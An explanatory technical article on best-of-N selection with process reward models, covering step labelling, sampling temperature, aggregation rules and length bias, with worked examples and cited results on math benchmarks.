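# Best-of-N selection with process reward models: how choosing among sampled reasoning chains changes final-answer accuracy

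## What best-of-N selection with step scores is

Best-of-N selection is a way to get more accurate answers from a language model without changing the model. The model writes N separate solutions to the same problem, a scorer rates each one, and the procedure returns the highest-rated solution. This can help because language models choose their words partly at random, so a second attempt usually takes a different course and may succeed where the first failed. In the version with step scores, a second language model rates each step of a solution separately. Researchers have studied this version mostly on mathematics problems, whose final answers a program can check. They have mostly used openly available models from 2023 to 2026, which are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026.

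### One problem, four solutions

The documentation for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a scoring model from Alibaba's Qwen team, includes a worked example. On Friday, neighbours put 18 pink plastic flamingos on Sue's lawn. On Saturday they take back a third of them, paint these white and return them. On Sunday they add another 18 pink ones. The task is to find how many more pink flamingos than white ones there are at noon on Sunday. Saturday ends with 12 pink and 6 white, and Sunday brings the pink ones to 30, so the answer is 24. The second step of the sample solution wrongly counts 18 pink flamingos at the end of Saturday, which leads to a final answer of 30. The model scores the solution's four steps 1.0, 0.19, 0.98 and 1.0.

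In the table, chain A is that solution with its real scores. Chains B, C and D, and their scores, are invented for this example.

| Chain | Course of the reasoning | Step scores | Product | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Counts the repainted flamingos as pink as well as white | 1.0, 0.19, 0.98, 1.0 | 0.19 | 30 |
| B | No mistake | 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.92 | 24 |
| C | Counts 30 pink ones, forgets to subtract the white | 0.99, 0.96, 0.95, 0.12 | 0.11 | 30 |
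| D | Leaves out Sunday's delivery | 0.98, 0.95, 0.21, 0.40 | 0.08 | 6 |

The generator is the language model that writes the solutions. Each complete solution is a chain of steps ending in a final answer, and the stored chains for one problem form that problem's pool. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives the whole chain one score and is trained only on whether final answers are right. An aggregation rule combines a PRM's step scores into one chain score. The table multiplies the step scores, and best-of-4 then keeps chain B and returns its answer, 24.

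Majority voting ignores the scores and returns the most common final answer, which here is 30, the wrong one. Weighted voting adds up the chain scores for each answer and returns the one with the highest total, which here is 24, with 0.92 against about 0.3 for 30. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sampled chain, and an estimate from this pool is one in four. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N chains is right. No selection method can exceed it, because none can return an answer that no chain reached. This problem counts as solved under pass@4 because one of its four chains is right.

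The selected answer depends on how the PRM scores each step. If the PRM had given chain A's faulty second step 0.95 instead of 0.19, chain A's overall score would have been 0.93, slightly higher than chain B's, and best-of-4 would have returned 30.

### Scoring only finished chains

Best-of-N selection happens offline. The PRM scores the chains only after the generator has finished all N of them, so the scores don't affect what is generated. In beam search, as Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VersaPRM*, the generator writes N candidate first steps, the PRM scores them, and only the best N/M are kept. The generator then writes M continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. A low early score therefore eliminates a line of reasoning before it reaches an answer. In early experiments for *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based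 feedback* (2022), however, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues found that using a reward model to select each step raised the final-answer error rate by 1 to 2% compared with selecting among full solutions.

The chains do not depend on the scorer, so the same stored pool can be used to test many scorers. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had InternVL2.5-8B write 16 chains per problem and used twelve scorers to choose from the same pools, so any difference in accuracy between two scorers comes only from which chains they chose. A large pool can also provide many smaller ones. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) generated 1,860 solutions per problem and drew repeated subsamples to see how much the result for a given N varies by chance.

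Offline selection samples as many chains for an easy problem as for a hard one. Li and colleagues also tested a method that avoids this by not working offline. It samples chains in batches and stops once the leading chain is reliably ahead. Otherwise, it cuts off a competing chain at a doubtful step and has the generator continue from there. The method used up to 33.57% fewer tokens (the words and word pieces that a model writes) than fixed best-of-16, with somewhat higher accuracy.

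### How a PRM works

A PRM is usually a language model trained to evaluate each step of a solution. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict a label after the last token of each step. The label is itself a token, so they could use standard training software. Qwen's PRM uses a special marker after every step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe this family of models in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They took a model already trained for mathematics and replaced the part that predicts the next token with two small layers that output a score. The step score is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the step belongs to the positive class.

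Training compares the predicted score r for each step with a label y, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. The usual loss for the step is −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]. For a bad step, a score of 0.19 gives a loss of about 0.2 and a score of 0.95 gives a loss of about 3, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly.

Scoring a chain takes little compute compared with writing it. The network computes an output at every position of a text in a single run, so one pass over a finished chain yields all its step scores. Each output depends only on the text before it, so the score of step 2 doesn't depend on step 3, even though the chain is already complete. Some newer PRMs, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls generative, first write a critique of the step and then derive a score from it, which requires generating extra text for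 every chain.

An ORM can be built exactly like a PRM but trained on different labels. Uesato and colleagues trained both kinds to output "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. For the ORM, they labeled every step of a solution by whether the final answer was right. For the PRM, they labeled each step by whether the solution was correct up to that point. Such step labels are the expensive part of a PRM.

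### Three sources of step labels

People can label the steps. Lightman and colleagues paid labellers to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labellers knew the right final answer but saw no reference solution, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. Finding the first mistake is enough to show that a solution is wrong, so stopping there keeps the work comparable to judging whole solutions.

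A language model acting as judge can replace the labellers. Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct look for the first bad step in about 84,000 chains on university-level subjects. When they checked a small sample from 30 questions by hand, they agreed with the judge on 83% of the chains it had passed and 70% of those it had faulted. Agreement on the passed chains fell to 7% when they removed the definitions of good and bad steps and the reference answer from the prompt. They removed both at once, so it is unclear which mattered more. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used neither step labels nor reference answers. They measured the probability a language model assigns to a "correct" or "incorrect" mark after each step, and trained a PRM to match the most plausible position of the first error.

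Monte Carlo labels require only the reference answer and a lot of computing. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) cut a solution off after a given step and had a model called the completer write eight continuations. The step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

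Labels based on eight continuations are noisy. A step from which the completer succeeds one time in ten still has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of getting a hard label of 1. Li and colleagues therefore train BetaPRM on the number of successful continuations, so that it predicts both a success rate and how far to trust that rate. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge placed the error at the same step, which left about 40% of their 860,000 samples. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) still reports that automatic labels tend to lag behind human or judge labels, and describes such filtering as a partial remedy.

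### Two meanings of a step score

The source of the labels also determines what the score means. Humans and judges assess whether a step is correct, while a Monte Carlo label measures how often a particular completer reaches the right answer from that step. Zhang and colleagues use "PRM" only for models that predict correctness and call models that predict future success "value models", but much of the literature uses "PRM" for both, as Gadetsky and colleagues note.

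A step's Monte Carlo label doesn't always match its correctness. A correct step in a hard problem may get a low label because the completer can't finish the solution, and an incorrect step may get a high one because the completer corrects the error or reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. For example, after chain A miscounts the flamingos, a continuation that recounts them would reach the correct answer, 24. If just one of eight continuations does this, the miscount gets a hard label of "good".

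The first meaning is also unclear for steps after a mistake. Chain A's third step adds 18 and 18 correctly, but its total of 36 pink flamingos is wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the correctness of such a step as ill-defined and instead labels the whole solution so far, which stays wrong after the first error. In their first trials, Zhang and colleagues deleted every step after the first bad one from the training data. A PRM trained this way has no examples of how to score steps after an error, which may be why the third flamingo step gets 0.98.

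Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, object that current reasoning models go back and correct themselves. For each step, their PRM predicts a probability α that the step breaks a valid solution and a probability β that it repairs a broken one. If p is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the probability that it is valid afterward is p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β. Suppose p is 0.19 after chain A's second step, and the third step has α = 0.02 and β = 0.05. The score rises only to 0.23, and it stays low until a step corrects the count.

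### Origins

The method began with outcome labels, which record only whether a solution's final answer is right. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems, and a "verifier" that ranked 100 sampled solutions to each test problem and returned the top one. This improved accuracy about as much as making the generator thirty times larger would have. They trained the verifier only on outcome labels, and acknowledged that it learned to accept some flawed reasoning as a result.

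Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, made the first full comparison of process and outcome feedback on the same problems a year later. When they used weighted voting to choose among 96 samples, 14.8% of final answers were wrong with their ORM and 14.1% with their PRM, so the human step labels improved accuracy very little. The ORM's predictions even agreed better with the step labels than with the final-answer labels it had learned from, though Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. Their PRM learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, then collected far more labels for the harder problems of the MATH benchmark, where their PRM clearly beat both the ORM and majority voting. They attribute the difference from the earlier result mainly to the amount of step supervision.

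### Present uses

One use of best-of-N selection is to raise accuracy without retraining the generator. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) explains that the generator's parameters stay the same, but answering each question takes more computation. In tests by Li and colleagues, InternVL2.5-8B solved 52.77% of the problems in MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with images, in a single attempt, and 62.30% using best-of-16 with the best of their PRMs.

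The other use is to test PRMs. Lightman and colleagues reasoned that a more reliable reward model will pick a correct solution more often, so best-of-N accuracy can measure its reliability. Zhang and colleagues report this accuracy alongside majority voting as a lower reference point and pass@N as an upper one. For eight chains from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, averaged over seven benchmarks, majority voting reached 66.2% and pass@8 was 74.7%, so a PRM could improve on voting by at most 8.5 points. The differences between new PRMs and existing ones are often much smaller. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026) reports that its new PRM averages 53.05% in best-of-16 selection with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct as generator, 0.70 points above BetaPRM and 0.81 above a standard PRM.

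## Sampling the chains: temperature and other settings

The sampling settings determine which chains a PRM can choose from. The most important setting is temperature, which controls how often the generator departs from its most likely next token. A higher temperature makes the chains more varied. On a hard problem, this can raise the chance that at least one chain is right, but it also produces more mistakes.

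### Temperature and top-p

At each position in a text, a language model computes a number, the logit, for every token it could write next. Sampling at temperature T picks token i, with logit zᵢ, with probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A low temperature concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest logits, and a high one spreads it out. At T = 0 the model always picks the top token, so all N chains are the same apart from numerical noise in the hardware, and choosing among 16 chains is no better than generating one.

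Suppose the next token in a chain about the flamingos is the number of pink ones on Saturday night, and only three tokens are possible: "12", "18" and "6", with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at T = 2 they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking is the same at every temperature.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. At T = 0.7 the three tokens have probabilities of 0.771, 0.185 and 0.044. With p = 0.95 the first two are enough, so "6" drops out and the others rise to 0.807 and 0.193. At T = 1 the first two add up to only 0.910, so all three stay. Top-p matters more with a real vocabulary, where thousands of very unlikely tokens can together have a noticeable probability.

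### Variety against accuracy

A chain contains many such choices. The table assumes five independent choices, each with the logits above. It compares a problem where the right chain always takes the top token with one where it must take the second-ranked token at one particular point.

| Temperature | Right chain takes the top token five times | Right chain takes the second token once, the top token four times |
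|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.066 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.048 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.020 |

When the model's top choice is right at every step, raising the temperature lowers the share of correct chains. When its top choice is wrong at one step, some randomness is needed to produce a correct chain, but too much makes errors at the other steps more likely. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) found one of these two patterns in almost all the questions they tested. They ran four open models on coding, mathematics and social-reasoning questions, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

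A real model's token choices are not independent, because one mistake makes further mistakes more likely. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) simulated this with a simple model in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*. After a bad token, the chance p of another bad one rises to 1 − (1 − p)², so 5% becomes almost 10%. After a good token, the chance falls again. As the temperature rises in the simulation, the share of bad tokens stays low at first and then climbs steeply. Du and colleagues found a similarly sudden jump in the uncertainty of real models' next-token predictions, which they take as a sign that quality is collapsing.

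An invented example with two problems shows what this means for a pool of 16 chains.

| | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right chains, problem A | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Share of right chains, problem B | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| Pass@16, problem A | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pass@16, problem B | 0 | 0.56 |
| Average pass@16 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Each pass@16 is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, where p is the share of correct chains. The higher temperature makes single chains slightly less accurate on average, but it raises average pass@16 from 0.50 to 0.78. Pass@16 barely falls on Problem A, because 16 chains nearly always include a correct one at either temperature.

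Best-of-16 gains this much only if the scorer picks out the rare right chain. A pool for problem B contains 0.8 right chains on average, so a right chain usually has to outscore about 15 wrong ones. If each wrong chain has an independent 5% chance of outscoring it, the right chain gets the highest score only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). Random selection is less accurate at the higher temperature (0.225 instead of 0.25).

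Majority voting gains almost nothing on problem B. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that a vote among very many chains returns the right answer only if that answer is the single most probable one. An answer that 5% of chains reach will rarely be the most probable.

### Why the best temperature changes with N

In the example, the low temperature gives the better average pass@N for one or two chains, and the high temperature for three or more. For each of the two problems alone, however, the same temperature is better at every N. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that this is true of any single problem. Pass@N always rises with p, so the temperature that gives the highest p also gives the highest pass@N.

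The best temperature for a set of problems can still change with N, because N changes how much each problem affects average pass@N. A small change in p changes pass@N by N(1 − p)^(N−1) times as much. For N = 16, this factor is 7.4 at p = 0.05 and 0.0005 at p = 0.5. The same small increase in p therefore raises pass@16 about 15,000 times as much on a problem like B as on one like A.

Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, uses this weighting to prove when the best temperature cannot fall as N grows. There are two main conditions:

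- At every temperature, a further increase must help the problems with lower success rates more, or hurt them less, in proportion to their current success rates.
- For each N, average pass@N must have a single peak as the temperature varies.

In one of Jeong's examples, the temperature setting t runs from 0 to 1. Half the problems are easy, with a success rate of 0.60 − 0.30t, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.25 + 0.15t. The best t is 0 for one or two samples, 0.32 for three, 0.54 for five and 0.67 for ten, and it approaches 0.78 as the number of samples grows.

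Without the first condition, the best temperature can fall as the number of samples grows. In another of Jeong's examples, a fifth of the problems are easy, with success rate 0.7 − 0.6t, and the rest are hard, with success rate 0.2 + 0.6t. For a single sample the best setting is t = 1, because most problems gain from a higher temperature. But at t = 1 the "easy" problems succeed only 10% of the time and the "hard" ones 80%. Extra samples then help the "easy" problems most, and these need a lower temperature, so the best t falls to 0.97 for two samples and 0.72 for three.

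The proof assumes independent samples and a verifier that always recognises a right answer. Jeong ran no models, so whether a given benchmark meets the conditions has to be tested by experiment. Jeong cites an earlier example of the best temperature rising with the number of samples. In the 2021 study of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, one model did best at a temperature of about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

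### When the scorer makes mistakes

Results for pass@N do not carry over directly to best-of-N. The clearest evidence comes from *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (December 2024), in which Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues varied temperature and N together. They sampled solutions to MATH problems from Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and measured both pass@N and the accuracy of best-of-N with a trained verifier.

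Pass@N rose steadily with N, and larger values of N went with higher best temperatures. Chow and colleagues describe the curve at each temperature as

pass@N ≈ exp(a(T) · N^b(T))

They fit a and b separately for each temperature. Both must be negative for the curve to rise towards 1. For example, they report 22% accuracy for a single sample from the 2B model and a pass@32 of 60.0%. A curve through these two points has a ≈ −1.5 and b ≈ −0.31, and gives a pass@8 of about 45%.

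With the trained verifier, lower temperatures generally gave better accuracy. At very low temperatures, accuracy improved as N grew, but at higher temperatures it eventually fell, and more quickly as temperature increased. Chow and colleagues attribute this decline to the verifier sometimes giving its highest score to one of the many bad solutions that a high temperature produces. At N = 32, the 2B model reached 26.8% accuracy with the verifier, compared with the ceiling of 60.0%. The decline was milder when both the generator and the verifier were 9B models.

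This verifier did not score steps, so a PRM might perform better or worse. The verifier's training data also came from a different generator, Gemini 1.5 Flash, so high-temperature Gemma text may have been especially unlike that data. Even so, the experiment shows that the temperature with the best pass@N can be a poor choice for best-of-N.

Du and colleagues compared temperatures using 128 samples per problem. On MATH, they took a majority vote. On MBPP, a set of short Python problems, they counted a problem as solved if any sample passed the unit tests. They call this best-of-N, but it is pass@N because the tests decide what is correct. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, relative to each model's best temperature, averaged over 13 models per task.

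| Temperature | MATH, majority voting | MBPP, any sample passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 10.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 7.2 | 4.2 |

The best fixed temperature is higher when one right sample is enough, as the theory suggests, although the tasks and most of the models also differ between the two columns. It also depends on the generator. Du and colleagues recommend 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task, which can take more randomness before their quality drops. Neither column measures best-of-N with a PRM, but its best temperature probably lies between the two, and closer to the second column the better the PRM is.

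### Mixing temperatures

A pool can combine chains sampled at different temperatures. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) sampled 1,024 chains per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one chain at zero. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen3-4B solved 60.0% with the 1,024 chains at T = 0.6 and 73.3% with all temperatures pooled. Pooling therefore solved four more problems but used about twelve times as many chains.

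The extra chains alone do not explain the gain. Wu and colleagues also drew 13,312 chains at one temperature. After GPT-5 screened out correct answers that rested on invalid reasoning, these chains solved no more problems than 1,024 did. Pooling temperatures still solved two more problems, a difference of 6.67 points.

The best temperature varied by problem, even though the average accuracy of a single chain hardly changed with temperature. One problem was to count the zeros of sin(7π sin 5x) between 0 and 2π. Two of 1,024 chains solved it at T = 0.7, and none did at T = 0.9. That difference could be due to luck, because if the true rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, a run of 1,024 chains would still contain no correct one about 14% of the time. Selection would also be hard on this problem. Wu and colleagues graded every chain against the reference answer, but a PRM would have to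 pick out 2 correct chains from 1,024 without that answer.

Orly and colleagues give a reason to expect less from mixing temperatures. In November 2026 they computed the best possible mix for each budget. It beat every fixed temperature by about 10% at some budgets, but was only modestly better than a single temperature chosen for the budget.

Mixing temperatures wastes some chains, because those sampled at a temperature that suits one problem are of little use on another. Suppose two problems each have a success rate of 0.05 at their own best temperature and zero at the other's, while a compromise temperature gives 0.03 on both. Splitting 32 chains evenly between the two best temperatures gives each problem a 0.56 probability of at least one correct chain, while using the compromise for all 32 gives 0.62. If the success rate at the compromise were only 0.02, that probability would fall to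 0.48 and splitting would be better. For rarely solved problems, splitting helps only if the success rate at a problem's own best temperature is more than twice the rate at the compromise. For most questions of similar difficulty, the temperatures that worked well overlapped too much to meet this condition.

An even mix of temperatures did only slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature, so it is a reasonable fallback when tuning is impractical. All these results are for pass@N. With a PRM, the chains sampled at the highest temperatures could also include the wrong ones that score highest.

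### Prompts, steps, length limits and duplicates

The prompt affects how many correct chains an answer-checking program can recognise. For general-purpose models, Du and colleagues put four worked examples before each problem so that the models would write their answers in the expected format. Models fine-tuned on the dataset didn't need them. A correct solution counts as wrong if the program can't find its final answer, which lowers pass@N at every temperature.

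Changing the prompt between samples also adds variety. In *S*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave each sample of a programming problem a different solved example. Examples that used the same technique as the problem, such as dynamic programming, raised pass@N for two Qwen models once there were at least four or eight samples. Examples chosen for similar wording mostly did not help. In the same work, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.7 improved pass@N, but raising it to 0.95 brought no further gain and made some models worse.

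A PRM also needs a marker for the end of each step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses a blank line (two newline characters) as the delimiter and reads each step's score at the delimiter's last token. If the generator writes its whole solution as one paragraph, the PRM returns a single score for it. If the generator puts blank lines around every equation, the same reasoning is split into many small steps, which changes the chain score under rules such as multiplying the step scores. It is safest to prompt the generator for the step format used in the PRM's training data.

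*The Weakest Link Tells It All* leaves out the delimiters for ImplicitPRM, a kind of PRM that computes its scores from the probabilities that two language models assign to the text. Inserting delimiters would therefore change the scores.

A token limit cuts off any chain that reaches it, usually before the final answer, and a chain without an answer counts as wrong. The steps it finished may all be correct and score highly, so best-of-N can select it over a complete chain. Removing chains without a final answer before scoring prevents this, but it can't recover the answers they would have reached. The loss is likely to be greatest on hard problems, which tend to need longer solutions. A limit of 1,024 tokens suits models that write short solutions. For Qwen3-4B in "thinking" mode, which produces long reasoning before the answer, Wu and colleagues allowed up to 96,000 tokens.

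If 16 sampled chains contain only four distinct texts, best-of-N has only four candidates to choose from, because a scorer gives identical chains identical scores. Duplicates are more likely at low temperatures, especially for short solutions. Sampling every chain with the same random seed by mistake can make them all identical. Removing duplicates saves scoring time and doesn't change the best-of-N choice, except in ties. Duplicates should be kept for a vote, because a vote measures how often the generator reaches each answer.

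### Choosing the settings

A temperature of 0.7 is common. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) samples 64 chains per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at T = 0.7, with top-p 0.95 and a limit of 1,024 tokens. Its chains for two other generators come from earlier work and were sampled with that work's settings. For code, Li, Cao and colleagues drew 16 samples at T = 0.7 without top-p. Chow and colleagues used T = 1.0 by default.

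Where held-out problems with reference answers are available, the choice can rest on a direct test:

1. Fix everything else first: the generator, prompt, token limit, top-p, PRM, aggregation rule and N.
2. For each held-out problem, sample a pool at several temperatures, such as 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. Pools larger than N allow repeated subsamples, which reduce the noise.
3. At each temperature, compute pass@1, pass@N and the accuracy of best-of-N with the actual PRM. Count the cut-off and duplicate chains as well.
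4. Choose the temperature with the best best-of-N accuracy, even if another has a higher pass@N. A rising pass@N with flat or falling best-of-N accuracy means that the PRM is missing the additional right chains.
5. Treat small differences as ties. With 200 problems and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 3.5 points, although comparing temperatures on the same problems usually reduces it. Du and colleagues treat all temperatures within 2 points of the best as equally good.
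6. Run the chosen temperature on the test problems, and repeat the search if the generator, the PRM or N changes substantially.

The held-out problems used to choose a temperature need not closely match the test problems in difficulty. Orly and colleagues randomly changed the mix of easy and hard questions, chose temperatures on the altered mix and tested them on the original one. Even under strong distortions, the temperatures chosen on about 90% of the altered mixes lowered pass@N by less than 10%. Problems that are very easy or very hard for the sampling budget have the same outcome at almost any reasonable temperature, so changing their share of the mix has little effect on which temperature is best.

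Du and colleagues choose a temperature using only texts sampled from the generator, without reference answers. Their method measures the average uncertainty of the next-token predictions at each temperature and picks the temperature where the logarithm of this uncertainty starts to curve upward, just before quality collapses. With majority voting on MATH, accuracy at the chosen temperature was on average 0.3 points below accuracy at each model's best temperature, compared with 0.8 points below for a fixed temperature of 0.7. For one Llama model, 40 samples were enough to find the temperature. When one correct sample is enough, they add 0.1 to the chosen temperature, but this adjustment assumes a perfect scorer and may be too large for a PRM.

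## Turning step scores into one score

The aggregation rule can change which chain best-of-N returns. In the flamingo example, the faulty chain lost because the product of its step scores was 0.19. But its final step scored 1.0, while the correct chain's final step scored 0.98. A rule that used only the final step's score would have returned the wrong answer, 30.

### Four common rules

For a chain of T steps with scores r₁, r₂, …, r_T, the usual rules are:

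- product: r₁ × r₂ × … × r_T
- minimum: the lowest of the scores
- last: the score of the final step, r_T
- mean: (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

The table applies them to three new invented chains.

| Chain | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four steps at 0.95 | **0.81** | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.99, 0.70, 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.70 | **0.99** | 0.89 |
| C | Ten steps at 0.97 | 0.74 | **0.97** | 0.97 | **0.97** |

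Chain A comes first under the product, chain B under "last", and chain C under the minimum and the mean. The best choice depends on what the step scores represent.

### What each rule assumes

Lightman and colleagues define a chain's score as the probability that every step is correct, and compute it as the product of the step scores. The probability that every step is correct is the probability that step 1 is correct, times the probability that step 2 is correct given that step 1 is, and so on, so the product equals it only if each step score is conditional on all earlier steps being correct. This reading is consistent with their training labels, which stop at the first incorrect step, so the PRM was trained to score steps that follow correct ones.

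Other PRMs, such as the one in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, score the whole solution so far. Suppose three steps each have a 0.9 chance of being right given the earlier ones. The ideal scores for the partial solutions are then 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73, and the last one is the probability that the whole chain is right. Multiplying all three gives 0.53, which is too low because it counts the first step's 0.9 three times and the second step's twice. "Last" is therefore the correct rule for such scores. The minimum should agree with it, because ideal scores of this kind never rise as the chain grows.

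The minimum can also make sense when each score is a step's own chance of being right. The chance that all steps are right can't be higher than the lowest score, or lower than 1 minus the sum of the steps' chances of being wrong. These limits are 0.97 and 0.70 for chain C, 0.95 and 0.80 for chain A, and 0.70 and 0.68 for chain B. Chain B is therefore never the most likely to have every step right, but either of the others could be. If the doubt about all ten steps in chain C comes from one question, such as whether the solution rests on a correct reading of the problem, the steps are right or wrong together and the chance that all are right is 0.97. If the steps' errors are independent, that chance is the product of the scores.

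The mean lets good steps make up for a bad one. A chain with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.05 has a mean of 0.896, slightly above chain B's 0.893, although it almost certainly contains an error. In mathematics, one error usually makes the answer wrong, so the mean has the weakest justification of the four.

"Last" assumes that the final score reflects the whole chain. The PRM has the whole chain as input by that point, but it may have learned to score only whether the final step follows from the one before. This would explain why the final step of the faulty flamingo chain scored 1.0.

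The rules also differ when a chain corrects itself, as chains from recent reasoning models often do. Suppose a chain makes a mistake in its second step and repairs it in the third, with step scores of 0.95, 0.10, 0.95 and 0.96. It scores 0.09 under the product rule, 0.10 under the minimum and 0.96 under "last". Under the first two rules, it will probably lose to a wrong chain whose steps all look plausible.

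### More steps, lower product

Each additional step multiplies the product by a number below 1. At 0.97 per step, the product is 0.74 after ten steps, 0.54 after twenty and 0.40 after thirty. Chain C would have a higher product than chain A if it had six steps instead of ten. One step at 0.70 lowers the product about as much as twelve steps at 0.97.

This is reasonable if the scores are accurate, since a longer argument has more places to go wrong. It becomes a bias if the PRM scores clearly correct steps below 1. If each such step gets 0.98, a flawless solution scores 0.90 with five steps but 0.67 with twenty. A five-step solution with one doubtful step at 0.75 scores 0.69, which beats the flawless twenty-step solution.

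Lightman and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias of this kind in their own results, but a long solution could still be ranked first. On a problem that asked for tan 100° + 4 sin 100° to be simplified, only 0.1% of the generator's solutions were correct. The solution that their PRM ranked first out of 1,860 was correct and had more than twenty one-sentence steps. The competing solutions may have been just as long, though, and the bias affects the choice only when solutions in the same pool differ in length.

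Taking the T-th root of the product removes the direct penalty for length. The three chains then score 0.95, 0.88 and 0.97, and chain C ranks first. But the result is no longer the probability that the chain is right, and adding easy steps can raise it.

### How the text is cut into steps

The number of steps depends partly on formatting. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned their generator to put each step on its own line, while Zhang and colleagues split solutions at blank lines.

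Suppose a program splits each step of chain A in half. A PRM might score each half higher than the full step because less could go wrong in it, or it might give each half the same score as the full step.

| Chain A | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps at 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Eight steps, scores rise to 0.975 | 0.81 | 0.975 |
| Eight steps, scores stay at 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

If the scores rise, the product stays the same but the minimum rises above chain C's 0.97, so chain A ranks first under both rules. If the scores stay at 0.95, the minimum is unchanged but the product drops below those of chains B and C, so chain A falls from first to last under the product rule. A change in formatting can therefore alter the ranking under either rule, depending on how the PRM responds to it.

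Trivial steps can inflate the mean. Adding twelve of them, each scored 0.99, to chain B raises its mean from 0.89 to 0.97, just above chain C's, although the doubtful step is still there. The "last" score depends on where the final step begins. If a chain ends with a separate line such as "The answer is 24", the chain's score is the PRM's score for that line.

### Wordy steps

Step length also matters. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened existing solution steps without changing their content, either by duplicating text or by having a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite the steps more wordily. The PRM consistently gave the longer versions higher scores.

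They correct a step's score r with the formula

r* = (r − c) · σ(b) − αℓ

Here ℓ is the step's length in tokens, and α sets the size of a direct penalty for length. The number b is the output of a second model, which learns to predict the part of the score that reflects wordiness. This model's input has random noise added to discourage it from using the step's meaning. The function σ turns b into a number between 0 and 1, and the constant c controls the strength of the correction.

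Zheng and colleagues then ran best-of-16, scoring each chain by its lowest step score. The table shows average accuracy on two benchmarks, MATH500 (500 problems from MATH) and GSM-Plus (a harder variant of GSM8K).

| Generator | Original PRM | Correction added to the same PRM | PRM and correction trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 57.9 | 60.1 | 61.5 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 48.2 | 49.2 | 49.3 |
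| MuggleMath-13B | 44.8 | 45.5 | 45.9 |

The middle column is cleaner evidence because the PRM itself did not change. With the Llama generator and joint training, the chosen solutions were also about 40% shorter. Subtracting a simple length penalty barely helped (58.2 with the Llama generator), so favouring short steps is not enough by itself. The correction also raised the score of an existing PRM from the Qwen team from 59.5 to 61.7 with the same generator.

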